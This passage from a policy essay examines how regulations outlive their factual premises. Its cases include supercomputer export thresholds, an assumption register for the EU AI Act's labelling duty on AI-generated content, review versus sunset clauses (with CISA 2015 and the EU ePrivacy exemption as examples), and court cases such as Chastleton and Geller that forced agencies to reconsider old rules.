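The third premise was weakening because manufacturers were selling faster machines every year and buyers could link ordinary ones together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. Ten machines rated at 1,000 MTOPS each add up to 10,000 MTOPS in theory, though less in practice because they have to exchange data. An exporter could ship each one under a 2,000 MTOPS limit.

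Goodman and colleagues concluded that the government could not effectively control the export of certain computers, and identified the limit of effective control. President Clinton announced a major relaxation of these controls in October 1995. Georgia Tech's page on *Building on the Basics* describes the study as much of the basis for that change, for new export regulations and for a renegotiated agreement with Japan. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1998 that the decision was based on the view that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffectual, damage the credibility of export controls and burden an important industry. Further increases in the threshold followed under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush.

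A written list of premises quickly led to a changed rule, four years after the 1991 warning. It helped that the administration had asked for periodic reviews before it knew what they would find, that the president could change the limit without a new statute, and that computer makers were eager for him to do so. Critics objected that he had approved the new policy after very little public debate, and worried that other countries might use the machines for purposes such as designing advanced conventional weapons and secretly testing new ones. A subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs later held a hearing on GAO's review of the decision.

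The critics had identified a gap in the method. If a computer cannot be controlled, licensing it is wasted effort, but the computer is no less dangerous. A government that keeps raising a limit for this reason should also ask what else might protect it against the weapons. In assumption-based planning, that protection would be the hedging action. The same applies to compute thresholds for AI, which may stop working long before regulators have a replacement.

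Manufacturers advertised the speed of their computers, so three university researchers could work out which machines were on sale. But an outside team would need the AI companies' help to repeat the exercise for California's compute threshold.

### A register for the EU's AI labels

A regulator can combine both methods in a register, a table that gives each assumption a signpost, a data source and someone responsible for checking it. The EU's duty to label AI-generated content is a good subject for a register because it is too new for anyone to have a stake in calling it a success or failure.

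Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect, and requires people and organisations that use a generator to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

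The AI Act helps someone scrolling through a feed only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives editing and uploading, the platform reads it and displays a label, and the viewer notices the label and draws the right conclusion. The Act directly governs only the first of these steps and, for some users, a separate disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), platforms that merely distribute other people's content are not subject to these obligations, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

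Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested the later links on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They uploaded output from ten popular generators with standard AI marks attached, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. The platforms also commonly removed the marks after upload. The researchers then collected 10,722 public posts and had experts examine 500. Of the deepfakes the experts identified, 33% carried a platform label, and the deepfakes reached a median of 160,000 views. The results were published in September, weeks after the duty began, so they are a baseline and provide little evidence of the law's effect.

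The register below uses these results and others. Its signpost values are illustrative, and a real regulator would have to defend each one.

| Assumption | Signpost | Data source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators mark what they produce | More than 20% of sampled deepfakes come from tools that add no mark | Tests of popular generators, including downloadable ones | National market surveillance authorities |
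| Marks survive ordinary handling | Detectors miss more than 10% of marked files after cropping, compression or a screenshot | Providers' test results, repeated by an independent laboratory | AI Office |
| Platforms turn marks into labels | Fewer than 80% of marked test uploads get a label | The upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, repeated twice a year | Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act |
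| The people who make harmful deepfakes have a duty to disclose them | Private individuals post more than a third of deepfakes with over 100,000 views | An expert-checked sample of posts, with platforms' records of which accounts earn money | European Commission, as author of the guidelines |
| AI-made posts are the exception | More than half the posts in ordinary search results are AI-made | Regular counts on each platform | AI Office |
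| No single marking technique is good enough | One technique passes a recognised benchmark on every legal requirement | Published benchmarks | AI Office |

The platform assumption has already failed by this measure, since 61% is well below 80%. Generators that had until December to comply did not cause the shortfall, because every file in the test already carried a mark. The AI Office, which supervises the largest AI providers, has no power under Article 50 to make a platform display a label for someone else's video. The relevant law is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent markings as one optional measure. If the register had a single owner, that owner would see the failure but be unable to act on it.

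The two results also bear on the first assumption. Suppose platforms label 61% of marked deepfakes, as in the upload test, and none of the unmarked ones. For 33% of all deepfakes to have a label, about 54% must have arrived with a readable mark (0.33 / 0.61 = 0.54). If platforms recognise some unmarked deepfakes by other means, the share must be even lower. So nearly half of the deepfakes, or more, probably reached the platform without a usable mark. The estimate is rough, since real posts differ from test files, and it cannot show whether the generator never added the mark or the poster lost it before upload. The first two rows of the register therefore need separate tests.

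Some generators will never add a mark. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but the guidelines do not cover open-source components such as models that are not complete systems. Someone can download a model, run it at home and skip the marking step. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked the drafters of the accompanying code of practice for stronger requirements on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for stronger public reporting. Better reporting would give a register of this kind more information to draw on. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the largest commercial generators are the least likely to leave out the mark.

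The fourth assumption concerns who has to disclose. Under the guidelines, a person who uses AI to make deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media has no duty to disclose. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so the duty covers a creator with advertising income but not a hobbyist with the same audience. Platforms know which accounts they pay, but outside researchers usually have to guess. As with British imprints, a viewer cannot tell whether the person behind an unlabelled video had a duty to label it.

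The fifth assumption is about the rest of the feed, so it is easy to overlook. A label is useful when it marks something unusual. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found AI-generated material in roughly 25% of the posts in top search results for common hashtags. Suppose a feed has 100 posts, 25 of them AI-made, and platforms never label a genuine post by mistake.

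| Share of AI-made posts that carry a label | Labelled posts | Unlabelled posts that are AI-made | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| 33% | 8 | 17 of 92 | 18% |
| 61% | 15 | 10 of 85 | 12% |
| 90% | 22 or 23 | 2 or 3 of 78 | 3% |

When a third of AI-made posts are labelled, a viewer who assumes that unlabelled posts are authentic is wrong about nearly one in five of them. Labelling only a third can also do harm. Some of the experiments that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that people become more inclined to believe misleading, unlabelled AI content when other posts are labelled. If AI-made posts rose to half the feed and the labelled share stayed at a third, 40% of unlabelled posts would be AI-made. It might then be more useful to label authentic recordings.

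The last row is unusual because its premise is written into the code itself. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to use two layers of marking for most images, audio and video: signed metadata, which is a record attached to the file, and an invisible watermark in the content. The requirement opens with the words "So long as no single marking technique can" and applies only while no technique meets all the legal standards alone. When one does, a company can switch to it without anyone amending the code.

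This is an elegant way to draft, and more rules could use it. But the company that would save money by dropping a layer must also supply the proof. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. The condition also relaxes the duty if marking gets better, but the code has no matching clause that applies if people learn to strip out both layers.

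The AI Act is poorly suited to that case. Providers must make their marks effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as this is "technically feasible", which the Commission interprets to mean that nobody has to use a solution that does not yet exist. If free tools that remove every known watermark became common, providers could still comply with the law while most deepfakes circulated without marks. Inspectors would find few breaches, so the authorities would learn of the failure only by testing whether marks survive. Someone therefore needs to be specifically responsible for that test.

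The tests are inexpensive. Uploading five files from each of ten generators to four platforms makes 200 uploads. If 61% of them received a label, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the 80% signpost had been missed. The sample of real deepfakes costs more because experts have to examine each post, and it depends on platforms letting researchers collect posts.

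## Scheduled reviews and sunset clauses

A register of assumptions is useful only if officials go back to it, and lawmakers can make that more likely by writing a date into the rule. A review clause requires an official body to evaluate the rule by that date, but the rule stays in force if nobody acts. A sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless lawmakers renew it.

### What happens if nobody acts

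Legislatures revise few of the rules they could revise, a complaint made in the older works in Salvador's sample, so what happens to a rule often depends on the default. If the legislature doesn't act, a rule with a review clause stays in force even when it is stale, and a rule with a sunset clause expires even when it is sound.

The table follows 100 rules that reach their date together. Ten are stale, and all the percentages are invented.

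| Design | What lawmakers do | Stale rules left | Sound rules lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Amend 30% of the rules that reviewers find stale | 7 | 0 |
| Sunset clause, every rule examined | Renew 95% of the sound rules in time and none of the stale ones | 0 | 4 or 5 |
| Sunset clause, bulk renewal | Renew 95% of all the rules without examining them | 9 or 10 | 4 or 5 |

A sunset clause removes more stale rules than a review clause only if somebody examines the rules first. If lawmakers renew rules in bulk, a sunset clause does worse than a review clause on both counts. Renewing selectively is also a lot of work, since lawmakers have to renew about 85 sound rules to get rid of 10 stale ones, while under a review clause they have to pass a law only for the rules they want to change.

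Letting a rule expire by default also gives bargaining power to anyone who can block its renewal, because its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas under a scheduled review a majority is needed only to change it. In 2017 Texas legislators failed to pass a bill that would have kept several agencies alive, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used the need for a special session to press for a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature then renewed the agencies, and the bathroom bill failed.

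The harm from a lapse depends on the type of rule. If a rule imposes a duty on firms, its expiry frees them, so they gain from delays in renewing it. If it gives them permission or legal protection, they lose when it expires, so they lobby for renewal. Leaving an outdated rule in force is also risky. Some scholars in Salvador's sample warned that a government could revive a dormant statute and enforce it selectively against people who no longer expected it.

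### American agencies and their old rules

American presidents have often told agencies to re-examine their rules. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order covered cases where "technology, economic conditions or other factors have changed", and Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton issued orders or set up programmes of their own. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for the results of these efforts and found a public account of only one, Bush's 90-day review of 1992. A senior adviser from his own party later wrote that it was difficult to pinpoint specific changes it led to.

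The three researchers then collected 32 federal initiatives that officials or lawyers had described as ways of revisiting existing rules. Most concerned health, safety or the environment. They kept only the initiatives that had happened and had dealt with the substance of rules, which eliminated more than half. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Nor could they confirm that the FAA had carried out its plan to regularly ask the public to name the agency's three worst rules.

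They also required an advance commitment to reconsider the rule and an organised effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The national highway safety agency published a series of studies of how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

Five of the 32 programmes passed every test. They covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. That share probably overstates how common such planning is, because the list contained only programmes with some reputation for reviewing rules. But the search was informal, and the researchers thought others might turn up.

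The air pollution programme is the most fully developed. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists first summarise what is known about a pollutant's effects on people, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard to the head of the agency.

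The EPA has not kept to the five-year schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Still, by 2010 it had reviewed the standards for all six pollutants, tightening some and relaxing others. It had changed the standard for airborne particles three times since 1980. It first regulated the total weight of suspended particles, a measure aimed at visible black smoke. Studies later linked the harm most strongly to smaller particles, so the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and then added a limit for those under 2.5. The reviews gave the agency occasions to replace a poor proxy for danger.

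That correction mattered a great deal. McCray and colleagues cite a government estimate that clean air rules produce about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and another analyst's calculation that particle controls account for 90% of that share. Together, these figures imply that particle rules produce about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. No comparable pollutant went without scheduled reviews, so nobody can say how much later the EPA would have changed its measure without them. But Congress did fund a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think attracting such funding is a main advantage of a fixed review date, because few people will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

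Agencies had reasons to dislike the idea. Officials said their budgets barely covered new rules, and a rule that may soon change is harder to enforce. More surprisingly, neither industry nor campaigners pushed for reviews, although both often complain that agencies get rules wrong. The researchers guess that firms value stability more than accuracy, and that campaigners fear losing to better-funded opponents if an old argument reopens. Reviews are therefore most likely when outsiders impose them, as Congress did with the EPA's air pollution reviews.

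The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 imposes a much broader duty, which has had less effect. It requires agencies to review, within ten years, each rule that has a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. They must consider how far technology has changed since they last evaluated the rule, which is close to asking whether its assumptions are out of date. But the agencies themselves judge which rules have a significant effect. In the 1990s GAO found that they interpreted the duty very differently and that some had done little to carry it out. McCray and colleagues included these reviews among their 32 initiatives, but not among the five that qualified.

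### Review clauses in the European Union

European lawmakers routinely include review clauses in laws. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined laws from four departments of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and carries out most of the reviews. Of 34 laws adopted between mid-2014 and the end of 2016, 32 had a review clause.

The clauses were often vague about what the Commission had to deliver. Some required a "review", others an evaluation or a report on application, and the institutions had not agreed on what any of these terms meant. The timing followed no clear pattern. One law required a full evaluation three years after it began to apply, while another required only an implementation report after ten years.

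Of the 85 reviews that the auditors checked for timing, 69 missed the legal deadline, and the average delay was just over a year. Full evaluations were more than 16 months late on average. The Commission rarely explained the delays. Some arose because national governments were late in putting the law into effect or sending their data.

The data were often inadequate as well. Only 73 of 102 laws obliged national governments to collect information about how the law was working. Two-thirds of the completed reviews acknowledged problems with their evidence, such as missing figures or too few replies to a consultation.

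The auditors then tracked 77 reports that the Commission had sent to Parliament and the Council, the body of national ministers. Within six months, Parliament's committees had discussed 17 of them and the Council's working parties had discussed 27. Lawmakers may have used others later, so these counts may understate the reports' influence, but a rule stays the same unless lawmakers act on what they read.

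In November 2013 a European Commission review acknowledged that the laboratory test for car emissions might not represent real driving and that cars could be exceeding the legal limits on the road. Two months later the Commission published its assessment of a new proposal on vehicle pollution, but the assessment took no account of this finding. In September 2015, almost two years after the review, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected when they were being tested.

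These results come from one of the better systems. In 2015 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ranked the EU fifth among its members for this kind of review. Research for the auditors found that only 14 of 32 countries had a clear system.

### The American states, Texas and Australia

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, and within about five years some three dozen states had one. These laws set expiry dates for government agencies, many of them small boards that licensed trades, in the hope that legislators would close the useless ones. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

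Richard Kearney, a political scientist who surveyed the states that year, found that reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed fewer agencies than supporters had hoped. Lobbying was part of the reason. Members of a licensed trade often like the board that keeps competitors out, so they turn up to defend it, while customers who pay slightly higher prices don't turn up to oppose it.

Texas kept its 1977 sunset law and put more work into the reviews. A Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, examines each agency about every 12 years. The commission's own staff publish recommendations, the commission takes public testimony, and the legislature then has to pass a bill or the agency closes. Texas has abolished or merged dozens of agencies this way, but it has kept most of the agencies it reviewed and changed how they work.

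The commission reports savings many times larger than its costs, but it calculates these figures itself. They can't be used to tell which changes legislators would have made anyway, and they leave out improvements an agency makes before its review because it knows one is coming. Better evidence for the Texas design is that other states copied the expiry date without the staff and then abandoned the effort.

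Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most regulations made by ministers and agencies expire about ten years after they are registered. The government publishes a list of those due to expire about 18 months ahead, so departments have time to replace the ones they still need. Forgotten rules lapse without anyone having to make a case for repealing them.

Sunsetting is less reliable for rules that are still in use. Thousands of older regulations went onto the register at about the same time, so their expiry dates bunched together, and a department with many to replace in one year is tempted to reissue the old text. The government can legally postpone some dates so that officials can review related rules together. Counting how many regulations expired reveals little about whether anyone checked the assumptions in the ones ministers remade.

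### A cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 a ten-year life. CRS's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research service, explains that the Act lets companies share details of attacks, such as the address of a malicious website, with each other and the government. The Act also protects them from lawsuits, antitrust liability and public disclosure of what they share. The ten years ended on the last day of the government's financial year, and Congress had passed neither a renewal nor a budget.

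| Period | Legal protections |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for the original ten years |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed during a partial shutdown |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending bill |
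| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives the dates of the lapses, citing official guidance. The protections do not cover new activity during a lapse, so a company that shared attack details on 5 October 2025 had to rely on other law, while one that shared them on 5 December was covered.

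Few people in Congress oppose the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long renewal has support in both parties. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will not agree to a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He says he has had the amendment ready for more than two years. The expiry date lets him withhold renewal until he gets it. If the Act had contained a review clause instead, he would have had to win a majority for his amendment on its merits.

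Supporters have turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators in November to include a ten-year renewal. Only the House version contains one.

The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) reports that sharing continued during the first one, though companies had to reassess their legal risks. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange this information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". His members were the least likely to stop, because they already had agreements and were used to sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. CRS had warned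 that the market for some security services might collapse without the Act, but both lapses were too short to test that.

The sunset did bring attention to the Act's stale definitions. They do not mention AI, and they do not explicitly cover the control systems of pipelines and dams or devices such as home routers, which attackers now target. Daniel thinks the existing words could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would add attacks that copy a model by collecting its answers. He proposed a medium-length renewal to give lawmakers time to update the definitions. A House committee unanimously approved a bill with some changes in 2025, but the full House has not voted on it.

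Congress has instead extended the old text three times, each time inside a funding measure. The law is therefore an example of both failures in the last row of the first table, because lawmakers let it lapse by accident and then renewed it without examining it. The latest extension lasts until 11 December, about ten weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). That is too little time to evaluate a ten-year-old law while also negotiating a budget.

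### A European exemption that ran out

The EU's lapse began in December 2020, when a new EU definition brought messaging services under the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that protects the confidentiality of communications. Some of these services voluntarily scan users' messages for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find, and the change removed their legal basis for scanning. Lawmakers wrote a temporary exemption, which applied from August 2021, and planned to replace it with a permanent law.

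The Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022, but Parliament and the Council could not agree on it. In April 2024 they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. With the permanent law still under negotiation, the Commission proposed a second extension on 19 December 2025, 105 days before the exemption was due to end.

According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), Parliament would extend the exemption only if scanning were confined to known images and to users already under suspicion, while the Council would negotiate the length of the extension but not its scope. Talks failed on 16 March. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension, and the exemption expired.

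The Council then found that it could not extend a law that no longer existed, so its legal staff had to turn the entire old text into a new regulation, as the Council of the EU's *Statement of the Council's reasons* (2026) explains. The Council adopted this text on 2 July and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. The text would now become law if Parliament did nothing. To reject or amend it, Parliament needed an absolute majority of its members, 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

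Parliament reached that majority for an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council accepted it on 23 July, and CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028. Services had been without a legal basis for 111 days, and the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) notes that the new text does not apply retroactively.

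A supporter of sunset clauses can point out that this one worked, because it brought a law that intrudes on private messages back to elected representatives, who narrowed it. With only a review clause, the Council could have kept the old exemption by refusing to negotiate. But the 111-day gap also had drawbacks. A spokesperson for the Council's presidency said it would hurt efforts to save victims and prosecute abusers, and even members who wanted narrower scanning had not been arguing for an end to all scanning.

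The dates also had little to do with evidence about scanning. Lawmakers chose them based on when they expected other negotiations to end, and they were wrong twice. When the Commission reported on the exemption in December 2023, it found that the data from companies and governments were too incomplete to determine whether the scanning was proportionate. Lawmakers still extended the exemption four months later.

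### Temporary laws and legal certainty

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás defends temporary laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She argues that lawmakers often have to regulate a new technology before they know its effects. A permanent law commits them to their first guess, and waiting leaves people unprotected. A law with an end date lets them act early and reconsider the law when they know more.

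She treats experimental laws as a separate device. An experimental law departs from the normal rules for a limited time, and usually for a limited group or area, so that officials can compare the results with those elsewhere before extending the change to everyone. New York's road tests of self-driving cars resemble an experimental law, but seven years after they began, the state had neither adopted a permanent rule nor ended the tests. An experiment needs a question and a way of judging the answer in addition to a time limit.

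The usual objection to both devices is that they conflict with legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know the law and plan around it. A company that builds a product over five years cannot rely on a law that expires in two years. Experiments also raise a problem of equal treatment, because people in the test area live under different rules from everyone else.

Ranchordás answers that laws can change and still provide certainty. An outdated law is also unpredictable, since nobody knows how courts will apply it to a technology its drafters did not foresee. An end date announced years ahead is fairer than a sudden repeal. She accepts temporary unequal treatment if the experiment has a sound purpose and is proportionate to it.

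Her answer is convincing about the expiry date but less so about what follows. American companies had known since 2015 that their protections would end on 30 September 2025, but they could not know that the protections would return in November, lapse in January and return again in February. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to look for other legal grounds for sharing information. The law could remove much of this uncertainty by stating what happens after expiry, for instance that the protections continue for six months for companies already using them.

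Another objection to sunset clauses is that they encourage political fundraising. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax breaks give American legislators a regular opportunity to collect campaign donations from the firms that want them renewed. The objection is strongest for rules that benefit a few large firms. AI rules could easily be of that type, because a handful of developers would have the most to gain from every renewal or expiry.

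### Dates in AI laws

The main AI laws have scheduled reviews rather than expiry dates. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate it on set dates, and California's SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions. If reviewers miss a date or lawmakers ignore their findings, the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds remain unchanged.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 included a sunset clause under which it would expire in May 2025. The Act requires some businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI. It also created a state office that can relax rules for a company while the company tests a product under supervision, an arrangement close to the experiments that Ranchordás describes. Legislators extended the Act to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement in the same session.

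Utah's legislators therefore used the date to revise the law as well as renew it. They did so after one year, too little time to learn much about how the duty worked, and businesses had an obvious reason to want it narrower. A sunset on a safety duty for the largest developers would be riskier. The developers could wait for it to expire, and a single hostile committee chair could do to an AI law what Paul has done to the information-sharing law, even if most legislators supported the AI law.

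### When each device works

All five American programmes that qualified separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide what to do with the rule. The aviation programme does this most clearly by keeping the NTSB apart from the FAA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the NTSB's advice. By one count, the authorities have carried out more than 80% of the Board's recommendations.

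The transport department must answer the Board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, an advantage European reviewers lack. A similar duty to reply would address the auditors' finding that lawmakers seldom react to reviews. A sunset clause also gets a response, since lawmakers have to vote, but it does not give them an evaluation to read first. Texas pays staff to write one. Independence also requires steady funding. American nutrition standards were reviewed about every five years until core funding for the reviews ended in 1995, and since then reviewers have had to find sponsors for each new review.

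The evaluator needs data that officials began collecting when the rule took effect. The fuel meters in new European cars are a good model, because they were already recording when the Commission first compared official figures with real driving. Nobody can reconstruct such a record afterwards, as the Commission found when it tried to judge message scanning from incomplete reports. Early data collection matters even more for a sunset clause, because reviewers who lack data can ask for more time, but lawmakers facing an expiry date have to guess whether to renew the rule or drop it.

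The review date should depend on how quickly the rule's premise could become false. Under Commission guidance, an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data, and the auditors found that evaluations arrived 16 months late on average. That adds up to four years and four months. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of 1.9 a year, the lowest estimate given earlier for algorithmic progress, it would fall by a factor of 16 in that time. At the central estimate of six a year, it would fall by a factor of about 2,400. A review on that schedule would be nearly useless for a compute threshold, though reasonable for a rule about buildings.

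Shorter intervals help only partly, because a legislature that takes two years to pass a bill cannot keep up with yearly reviews. Very short terms also leave too little time for the examination they are supposed to prompt, as the ten-week extension of the American law did. For a threshold of this kind, lawmakers could require a review as soon as a signpost is reached, such as a leading model trained below the limit, and also set a fixed review date in case nobody reports it.

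The choice between a sunset clause and a scheduled review should depend on what the law would be once the provision expired. A sunset suits a pilot scheme or an exemption if people can tolerate a return to the ordinary rule for some months. For a duty that protects the public, a review with a deadline and a compulsory reply is usually safer. If lawmakers still want such a duty to expire, they can require the evaluation at least 18 months beforehand, which is the notice Australian departments get. The European Commission proposed its second extension with three and a half months left.

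## Courts and petitions that force a second look

Review and sunset clauses help only if lawmakers included them. Anyone a rule harms can go to court without waiting for a set date. In the United States, people can also petition an agency to change a rule and sue if it refuses. Both routes let outsiders make officials defend an old assumption with current evidence.

### Laws that outlive their facts

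So many government workers moved to Washington, D.C., around the time of the First World War that housing ran short. In 1919 Congress let a commission control rents there for two years, and the Supreme Court upheld the law as a temporary measure. Congress extended it in 1921 and again in 1922, declaring that the housing emergency continued. When the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house in August 1922, the building's new owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

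In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a Supreme Court case about rent control in Washington, Justice Holmes wrote that a law resting on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". He wrote that courts should respect what Congress declared about the present but did not have to accept an obvious mistake, and that a declaration about the future was only a prophecy. The government now needed fewer workers in Washington, and the property owners had sworn evidence of extensive construction. Holmes wrote that on the facts of 1924 the law no longer operated. The rent order dated from 1922, however, so the justices sent the case back for a trial court to establish the conditions at that time. They questioned whether the emergency still existed even though Congress had given the law an expiry date and renewed it twice.

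The Court applied the same idea to ordinary economic regulation in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). In 1923 Congress had banned interstate shipments of filled milk, which is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of butterfat, because it considered the product unhealthy and easy to pass off as real milk. The justices upheld the ban but accepted that a challenger could contest a law by showing that the facts behind it had ceased to exist. This is difficult, because an economic law survives if any reasonable set of facts could support it. The makers of Milnot, a filled milk, succeeded in 1972. By then shops were selling very similar imitation dairy products that the ban did not cover, and a federal judge in Illinois found it no longer rational to single out filled milk.

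The most disputed use of this reasoning is *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress chose them with a formula based on literacy tests and low registration or turnout, using figures from 1964, 1968 and 1972. In 2006 it renewed the requirement for 25 years and kept the formula, although by 2004 Black registration in Mississippi had risen from 6.7% to 76.1%, above the white rate. Five justices struck down the formula because it did not reflect current conditions.

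Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress was the right body to judge whether the need remained. Congress had held 21 hearings and compiled a record of more than 15,000 pages, which showed that federal officials had blocked over 700 discriminatory voting changes between 1982 and 2006. She compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. More generally, a premise can look stale because the rule is working, and judges who have only the improved figures cannot tell whether the improvement would survive repeal.

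### Petitions that reopen a rule

Agencies' rules are easier to challenge than statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act lets any interested person ask a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and the agency must give reasons if it refuses. Petitions matter because the deadline for challenging a new rule directly in court can be short (60 days for the FCC's rules), and the rule's assumptions usually go stale long after that.

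Henry Geller found a way past the deadline. He had been the FCC's general counsel in the 1960s, according to the Syndeo Institute's *Henry Geller*. In 1972 the FCC restricted which television signals cable companies could carry. It replaced parts of its own plan with terms from a deal between broadcasters, cable operators and copyright owners, because it expected the deal to help Congress pass a new copyright law. In 1974 Geller petitioned the FCC to restore several parts of its original plan. Congress passed the copyright law in October 1976, and six weeks later the FCC denied his petition, saying it contained no evidence on whether the rules were still justified.

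In *Geller v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that Henry Geller was nearly five years late to challenge the FCC's 1972 cable television rules, but that the agency's refusal to reconsider them was a new decision, which he had challenged in time. The judges found that the original justification for the rules had "long since evaporated" and that the FCC had never supplied another, so it had to determine whether the rules still served the public. The FCC later repealed the rules on distant signals and exclusive programmes. Broadcasters and programme owners sued to restore them in *Malrite of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* and lost.

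Geller's case was unusually simple because the rules had one stated purpose and Congress had fulfilled it on a known date. More often the new fact is a disputed study, as in a long fight over Tennessee walking horses. Some trainers hurt the horses' front legs, a practice called soring, to make them step higher in the show ring. Congress banned the showing of sored horses in 1970. In 1979 the Department of Agriculture prohibited leg chains heavier than ten ounces (eight for younger horses), relying on three test clinics that had appeared to clear lighter chains. It had also commissioned a study at Auburn University and said the results might lead to changes.

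The Auburn researchers finished in 1982 and found that ten-ounce chains caused bleeding and inflammation, while chains of six ounces or less did no harm. The department drafted a stricter rule that year but held it back to let the industry regulate itself. In 1984 an official acknowledged an "apparent inconsistency" between the existing rule and the law and research. He still withheld the stricter rule, and relayed the industry's remark that lighter chains would not produce the desired gait.

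In *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit said it would overturn a refusal to start rulemaking only in rare and compelling cases, but that courts should be especially alert when a petition is based on a "radical change" in a rule's factual premises. The department had defended its refusal in two sentences that gave no reasons. The court told it to explain the refusal or start rulemaking, but did not order a new rule because the department was better placed to judge the study.

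The Department of Agriculture refused again, this time with detailed objections, but questioning under oath exposed their weakness in *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng* (1988), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. An official had written that a test of ten-ounce chains on three horses was too small to rely on. Under questioning, he admitted that he had no evidence that more horses would have changed the result, and that he accepted another part of the study that also used three. The judge set aside the weight limits and ordered a new rulemaking. The judge's own reasoning was weak, because he declared the sample size irrelevant largely on the word of the lead researcher, but an earlier government study had found the same thing as the test.

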